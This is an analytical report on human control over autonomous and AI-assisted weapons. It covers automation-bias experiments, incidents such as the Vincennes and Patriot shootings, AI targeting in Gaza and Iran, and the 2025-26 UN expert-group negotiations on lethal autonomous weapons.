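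The effect of human control depends on what the person can do. Suppose a munition proposes 100 targets over many missions, of which 90 are tanks and 10 are civilian vehicles. An operator who must approve each strike correctly rejects 7 of the civilian vehicles but also wrongly rejects 18 tanks. The munition alone would have been right 90 times. With the operator, the system is right 79 times, because it strikes 72 tanks and spares 7 civilian vehicles. The operator therefore lowers overall accuracy but reduces the number of civilian vehicles hit from 10 to 3.

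An operator who can only refuse strikes causes delays and missed targets, while one who can redirect the munition can also cause wrongful strikes. An army can also cause more wrongful strikes by replacing an accurate autonomous weapon with a less accurate one aimed by a person. Missed targets may harm civilians too, if tanks that survive go on to shell a town.

Much of human control does not interfere with how the machine recognises targets. Excluding a road from the search area, for example, leaves the classifier just as accurate but gives it fewer chances to make a serious mistake. Accuracy in recognising tanks also does not settle whether destroying one is worth the likely harm to the people beside it. Article 36 holds that the law leaves this judgement to human beings, and that programming it into a machine in advance abandons the case-by-case assessment the law requires.

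Heyns (2017) goes further and argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force, even if machines become better than people at targeting and could save many lives. This position does not depend on any prediction about technology, but it means accepting deaths that a better weapon would have prevented. That is hard to justify to the people who would die, particularly when the autonomous weapon is a ship's gun that fires at missiles. The position is easier to defend for weapons that target people, where the ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably tell a lawful target from someone who is surrendering.

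## Does a person who approves or supervises attacks actually control them?

A person who approves or supervises attacks controls them only if that person can detect the machine's mistakes in time to act. Experiments and accident inquiries show that people often fail to do this, sometimes even when a screen in front of them shows the correct reading. People also overrule machines that are right.

### Experiments on automation bias

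Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine gave no alert. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both in students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students with a computer aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while students without one missed 3 percent of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

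In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. A supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the opinion was right.

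People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, the rate measures changes of answer rather than mistakes, and changing is sensible when the advice is right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin, so many had good reason to accept help.

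*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the AI's advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, and civilians 9.0 percent. The AI was wrong in only about half the rounds, so the rates when it was wrong were roughly twice as high, at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians according to the study's statistical model.

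This is encouraging for armies, but the cadets were students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and they were not under fire. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but they did not test this. The design may also understate the problem, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator at a radar console usually sees the machine's label first. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

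In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent when the suggestion was wrong. Like people who review targets, the radiologists were trained to interpret images and saw suggested labels for them, but they had more time and faced no enemy.

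### The *Vincennes* and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and displays their movements, but the crew chose the target and the captain gave the order to fire.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had recorded the flight accurately. When the captain decided to fire, the aircraft was above 12,000 feet, climbing, and flying at about 380 knots. Aegis could not identify the aircraft's type, but a crew member had called it an Iranian F-14 fighter after a separate device briefly showed a code that Iranian F-14s used. The device may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the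 airliner had just left, which was also an air base.

In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of them, but passed on the report without looking. That officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Another officer had stood up and suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain had raised a hand to acknowledge this.

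Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision, while also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats.

Medical experts who assisted the inquiry thought that stress had led the petty officer to perceive the attack the crew expected. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* also describes a fault in how the system labelled aircraft. The captain asked about track 4474, the airliner's original number, but by then the computer had renumbered the airliner and reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet, which really was descending. Both explanations could be true. The regional commander thought the false report might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the captain would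 probably have fired anyway.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as one where Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry contradicts this, since Aegis could not identify an aircraft as an airliner. But Aegis did give the crew accurate data, and the captain acted on a false account of that data.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew.

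The programmed description of such missiles was very broad because it covered types used worldwide, and the descending Tornado matched it. The crew could check whether an aircraft was friendly by sending an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not indicate. The battery also lacked the codes for a second kind of query that could have identified the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

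The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew followed their self-defence rules when they approved the attack, but they shot down an allied aircraft.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the automatic mode fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes how this safeguard failed in early April. The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries under its command were in automatic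 mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed it.

Hawley does not say how many seconds the officer had. An Army board found that the evidence available at the time was enough to justify stopping the interceptor after launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight. The officer had the authority to prevent the attack but did not realise that the order would start it.

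According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the Patriot missile defense system was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, which did not match conditions in Iraq. There it engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, so even a very low false-alarm rate could lead it to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

### Target lists in Gaza

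Outsiders know much less about supervision in recent wars, because armed forces have released few records. The most disputed case is Lavender, software that Israel's army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

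Israel's army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They also think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

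The software's existence is therefore documented, but the speed and quality of the reviews are still disputed. If the officers' account is right, checking that a target was male could reveal that Lavender had picked a woman by mistake, but not that it had picked a male civilian. If the other account is right, whoever set the threshold had much of the control. A lower threshold puts more people on the list, and more of them are likely to be civilians, so even careful reviewers have more mistakes to find.

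### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, a pilot commonly picks a target on video and locks the drone onto it, and software steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, reported that such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. That increase is a strong reason to use the guidance, but the figure does not measure how often the target was the right one.

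The pilot controls the choice of target but has little or no control after the link fails. If a drone locks on from 500 metres, flies at 25 metres per second and immediately loses its link, the pilot cannot call it off during the 20 seconds before it arrives. The loss of control is much greater with a drone that searches for its own target, as the Russian V2U reportedly does.

The evidence about most of these systems comes from manufacturers, intelligence services and examinations of wreckage. These sources can show what a drone can do, but rarely whether a pilot chose the target of a particular strike.

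### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by Palantir. Senior US officials said that it identified priority targets and helped choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek). Air Force Times reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A reviewer who receives a finished justification may find it easier to agree than to assess the strike from scratch.

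On the first day a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, although President Trump had suggested that Iran might be. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base, and officers had used outdated intelligence to produce the coordinates. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but a US official and another person confirmed the main points to The Washington Post (2026).

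Later reports, also based on unnamed sources, described missed chances to catch the mistake. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. As of July, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

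None of this establishes that AI chose the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and explains that reviewers with the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have had to compare them with older pictures to notice the changes. If the reports are right, people were present throughout the process and still did not prevent the strike.

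*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after the US military introduced the software, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

### How many mistakes a reviewer removes

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, the error rate that the officers gave for Lavender. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, 70 wrong targets pass. In general,

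wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − d)

where N is the number of proposals, e the share that are wrong and d the share of errors that reviewers detect. A reviewer who detects nothing leaves all 100 in place. The benefit therefore depends on the detection rate, and the mere presence of a reviewer adds nothing.

Reviewers may also reject correct targets, which changes how the detection rate should be read.

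| Review | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of errors, rejects no correct targets | 70 | 0 | 7.2% |
| Rejects 30% of all targets at random | 70 | 270 | 10% |
| Catches 90% of errors, rejects 5% of correct targets | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |

The random reviewer has the same detection rate as the reviewer above it and approves just as many wrong targets. But it only reduces the number of attacks, and those it approves are no more likely to be right. An army therefore can't show that its reviewers can tell right targets from wrong ones by reporting how many proposals they rejected.

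A second reviewer who also catches 30 percent would reduce the 70 remaining errors to 49 if the two work independently. But if both rely on the same old photograph, the second may catch none of the errors the first missed.

Faster software can cancel the benefit of review. If it proposes 3,000 targets with the same 10 percent error rate, 300 of them will be wrong. Reviewers who have a third of the time per target and catch only 15 percent of the errors would still approve 255 wrong targets.

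### Why supervision weakens

People have less time to check information when an engagement moves fast. The captain of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot crew each had about a minute, enough to look at one more reading but not to resolve a contradiction. Under that pressure, people tend to rely on whoever or whatever has been right before.

Having many targets to review has a similar effect, even when no single decision is urgent. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts had to check 1,000 targets in a day, they would have an average of 14.4 minutes for each, even without breaks or second opinions. Planners prepare many targets before a war begins, so we can't tell from the number of strikes in a day how long reviewers spent on each. But targets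 prepared earlier need to be checked again, as Minab showed.

When the radio link is lost, the supervisor can no longer intervene, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that this happens in the conditions where armies most need autonomy. Poor links can also deprive a supervisor of information, as when the Patriot crew could still fire but lacked the wider air picture.

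People become less watchful when nothing goes wrong for a long time. An American general investigating the Patriot shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes that a more reliable machine does make.

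Skills also decay when a machine does most of the work. Hawley explains that operators who only monitor a system are slower to notice something abnormal and to take over, because they have had little practice doing the task themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army concluded that the Patriot's automatic mode worked, so it used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley, who had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, writes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* reports that the Army still judges the readiness of Patriot units by their equipment.

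### What can help

Training seems to help if it covers the machine's failures. The crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising threats but not false alarms. Hawley recommends training crews on hard and ambiguous cases instead of drills, and giving them enough time in the job to become expert. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootings to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017, however, Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from education but do not separate it from other factors.

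Interface design can make checking quicker. On the *Vincennes*, crew members had to watch a changing number to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion with a simple explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an army that chose the interface its operators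 preferred might end up with more overreliance.

Independent information helps only if it reaches the person deciding. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, which was near the *Vincennes* and tracking the same airliner, correctly judged it to be a civilian flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain did not pass this on, assuming that the more advanced ship had better information. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times's report on Minab suggested automatically comparing target lists with public sources such as Google Maps. Software could flag a school for a person to examine, though public maps also contain errors.

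Waiting before firing gives both people and machines more evidence. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. After the F-18 shooting, the US Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch, which greatly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, according to Hawley. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation. An army planning strikes on buildings usually has more freedom to wait.

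The organisation around the operator determines whether these measures last. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares how the Army manages Patriot with how the Navy manages Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use the same tools very differently. An officer whose superiors reward speed will struggle to use the time that a better procedure provides.

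### People also reject correct advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to discard good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. That would support the argument that human control can make a weapon less accurate.

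These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets are close to the total number of easy rounds in which they had an AI adviser, so the count seems to include many rounds in which a cadet agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

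People working without AI also set a low standard for comparison. CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US military, reported that about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, American forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A machine that recognised sickles could have helped, even if it made other mistakes.

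The broadest evidence on how well people work with AI comes from outside the military. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who know a task well can also judge when to accept advice. A reviewer has little basis for disagreeing with an accurate targeting system without information beyond the system's own data, such as a recent photograph of the building.

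## What have governments agreed about human control?

Governments have agreed that lawful use of autonomous weapons requires "control and human judgment", but the agreement is not legally binding. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted it in September 2026. It omits several safeguards from earlier drafts, including a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable. In November, the convention's members gave the group until 2028 to work on an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

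The convention's members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, created the expert group in 2016 and endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, IHL applies to the weapons and people remain responsible for using them. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States, France, Russia and Britain objected to every reference to human control in the 2019 talks. The last principle added refers instead to "human-machine interaction". At the 2021 Review Conference, most members wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing this. In 2023 the members settled for a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging the kind of instrument.

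### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 would forbid states to use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or could never comply with IHL. It would also forbid the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Whether this second rule forbids a weapon depends on the circumstances. It might allow a munition in open desert, where it recognises tanks well, but forbid it in towns, where it confuses them with lorries.

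Anticipating a weapon's effects and limiting them are separate abilities. A commander may know from tests that a munition hits about three civilian vehicles in every hundred strikes, but have no means of keeping it away from a busy road. Another commander can limit the damage from a poorly tested munition by confining it to a single walled compound, but still can't tell whether it will hit the radar or the clinic beside it. The draft relies on existing law to determine how much foresight is enough, so a government that thinks the law requires little could accept the rule without changing its practice.

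The draft describes context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed" to keep a weapon's use and effects lawful, but does not forbid weapons that lack it. A version from November 2024 did contain such a ban, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under the December draft, states "should" secure human judgement and control through measures that include the following:

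- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Make sure that users can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission.
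- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The limit on changing mission parameters addresses weapons that come to differ from the version their makers tested. The deactivation measure is weaker than it looks because the draft joins its options with "and/or". A munition with a self-destruct timer and no radio link would satisfy the measure, even though nobody could recall it.

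Under other provisions, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train their operators and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". They should also make sure that commanders and operators understand what the weapons can and cannot do.

### "Control and human judgment"

At the group's final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Israel supported the change because the old word order could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Israel argued that people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it.

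Pakistan preferred the old word order, warning that "control" without "human" in front of it could be read as something a machine might exercise over itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) had a similar concern and, in its statement to the session, urged delegates to put "human" before both nouns. Norway also disliked the change but would accept it if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance.

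The more important dispute was whether a judgement made before launch is enough. The chair's text allowed direct or indirect control, provided people determined from the anticipated effects that the use would be lawful. Norway replied that the law also requires users to take constant care and to reassess an attack as circumstances change, so it wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon was operating. Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

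Norway replied that its wording did not require constant control. Users would have to be able to act on a judgement only when the law required them to make one. That might never happen with a ship's gun firing at missiles over empty sea, but it easily could with a munition circling a road for half an hour, for example if a bus broke down beside the target. Norway's wording would have required some way to call off that strike, whereas under the chair's text a careful judgement before launch might have been enough.

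The group adopted the reversed phrase. After the adoption, Italy said that under the report, people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Turkey had already said on record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

According to Reaching Critical Will, participants in an online consultation in January 2026 asked about previously agreed language on predictability that was missing from the December draft. The draft report of July 2026 included predictability again. Its paragraph 39(c), as the ICRC describes it, required the operation and functioning of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A traceable system leaves records that investigators can use to reconstruct what it did.

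The ICRC considered the paragraph essential. Together with the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, it was meant to put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Human Rights Watch also urged states to keep it. But Australia said it was difficult to use terms that have separate technical meanings, according to a UN transcript of the session.

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed concepts in IHL or as having a shared meaning. The chair kept the terms but added clarifications. The chair also changed the same paragraph to require only that a weapon could be understood, because states would find it difficult to ensure that anyone actually understood it.

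All four words were removed on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. They removed "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to its questions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that traceability, explainability and references to the weapons' design and development were also removed.

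Austria's public statement to a later meeting supports part of this account. Austria said that "a few delegations" had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. It did not name those delegations.

A government could reasonably resist "explainable", since nobody can yet fully explain the output of a large learned system. Read strictly, the word would have ruled out most weapons that use such a system. "Reliable" is harder to object to on practical grounds, because engineers routinely measure reliability and armies pay for it. Traceability may require little more than saving the sensor recording and the software version. A legal objection to these words is more plausible. Before the deletions, the United States had said that the text must distinguish correctly between legal principles and other recommendations.

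The effect of dropping the provision on reviewing targets is less clear. If the provision meant that a person had to check every target before an attack, it would have ruled out autonomous weapons altogether. The closest passage in the December draft requires a human to assess legal obligations with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander could do that before launch without seeing a particular target.

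### The report adopted in September 2026

The report's official adoption date is Friday 4 September. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while keeping the same official date. According to Human Rights Watch, the session ended in the early hours of Saturday 5 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement later that day, which explains why some accounts give the later date. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the final report separately from the drafts of 7 July and 3 September.

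The chair summarised the outcome the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. He listed a characterization of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations based on international humanitarian law, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

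| Provision | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Apparently kept |
| The human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Absent | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
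| Limits on making and transferring unlawful weapons | Included | Included | Removed |

Paragraph 32 of the July draft contained the ban on unforeseeable effects. On the last evening, Turkey still listed it among the paragraphs worded with "must", which suggests that the rule survived. If so, states kept part of the demand for predictability, because a commander can't anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. But testers and buyers lost a standard they could have applied before the weapon reached a commander.

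The chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons on 3 September, before the final negotiations. Some delegations would not accept "shall", the usual verb in treaties, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. France later said other matters were missing from the report or needed more work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

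The characterization depends on what a weapon can do, so it may cover more than some armies expect. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before adoption that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph. The group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A drone that can select and engage targets by itself therefore meets the characterization even if its owner normally has an operator approve each target.

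Campaigners and the chair describe the legal scope differently. Human Rights Watch says the text narrowed from international law in general to IHL. In the chair's summary, people must ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording close to what the United States had proposed. Norway had said during the session that it understood this wording to also cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. The wording does not cover police use in peacetime.

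### What governments and the ICRC want

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. The ban on targeting people would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the phrase that defines anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC points to the difficulty of recognising soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. It adds that police forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law generally allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

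The pro-treaty states include Austria, Brazil, Ireland, South Africa and many others in Africa and Latin America. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 in August, 66 of them members of the CCW. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members (about 55 percent). Austria argues that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion will not resolve what the last one left open. Panama wanted the group to meet for at most five days if it received no mandate to negotiate, because it would only repeat ten years of discussion.

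The United States opposes a new binding treaty and treats human control as a way to comply with the law. According to Varella, it told the group in 2025 that human control was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, and that states should instead set out the existing rules in detail, along with specific measures for following them. After the September session, it praised the report and asked for several more years of work, with more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also suggested that states voluntarily share information about their practice. Le Poidevin reported that, according to diplomats who spoke to Reuters, Washington had formally approached at least six countries to seek support for its position on the draft.

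The reported deletions removed several specific measures, which is hard to reconcile with the American preference for such measures. The United States may have considered those measures badly defined or legally inaccurate. If so, the proposed subgroups could write better ones.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have major advantages and could reduce harm in war. Russia calls human control important for complying with international humanitarian law, but says that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. This would let a government accept the principle and still be the only judge of whether its own weapons complied.

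Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. It is not a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and it did not want the word "must" to imply that the protocol's rules bind it. Turkey also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a treaty, and said the report should not require states to share source code or training data.

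China welcomed the report and asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. This is in line with its earlier position that a treaty should wait until states agree on which weapons it would cover. India wants the group to keep deliberating without stigmatising new technology or impeding research. It points out that states face different security conditions and warns against parallel sets of rules. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

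Israel considers existing IHL sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. In the September debate, it proposed wording under which states "can include, where appropriate" the measures for human control. The ICRC opposed making the measures optional, arguing that they set no numerical limits and already reflect what armed forces do. It noted that some require a user only to be able to do something, not to actually do it.

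### Does existing law already require human control?

Israel and the United States say that IHL contains no separate requirement of human control. The ICRC says that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but requires people to control the weapon's effects in each attack. These positions are closer than they sound, because all three accept that users must comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

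The ICRC's reading has good support in the first Additional Protocol of 1977. The protocol forbids attacks with weapons or methods whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. It places the duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". People cannot carry out these duties without some ability to foresee and restrict what a weapon will do. Several military powers, including the United States, India, Israel and Turkey, have not joined the protocol, but customary law binds them to the basic rules of distinction and proportionality.

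Existing law therefore requires a kind of human control, but no rule requires a person to approve each target, watch the weapon after launch or be able to call it back. IHL also does not forbid autonomous weapons that target people as a class, or specify how long and over how large an area a weapon may search.

The duty to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military illustrates the gap. If nobody is watching a munition, a bus could stop beside the target without anyone noticing. One government could conclude that it had not broken the rule, because nothing had become apparent. Another could reply, as Norway suggested, that constant care requires users to keep some means of noticing and responding. Judges could settle the question only after a strike had led to a case.

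The law is clearer in extreme cases, such as a munition that is as likely as not to hit a civilian vehicle. A specific rule, such as a limit on flight time, would help most where the risk is low and lawyers disagree about whether it is acceptable.

States have added specific rules to general ones before. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons, although the law already prohibited causing unnecessary suffering. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, when indiscriminate attacks were already illegal. Those who oppose a new treaty can reply that autonomous weapons are a much broader class than mines or lasers and that some may spare civilians. That is a good argument against banning the whole class, which the ICRC does not propose, but a much weaker one against limits on targets, time and area.

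### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the Review Conference endorse its report and decide by consensus how to continue. Pro-treaty states wanted a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument. The conference changed the verb to "elaborate", extended the group's work until 2028 and did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. Stanciuc reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

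A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. Unlike that committee, the group on autonomous weapons has not been told to write a convention, so its work could end in a binding protocol, a political declaration or a set of voluntary practices. Until states decide which, they may struggle to agree on the text, because a government that would accept strict wording in a declaration may refuse it in a treaty.

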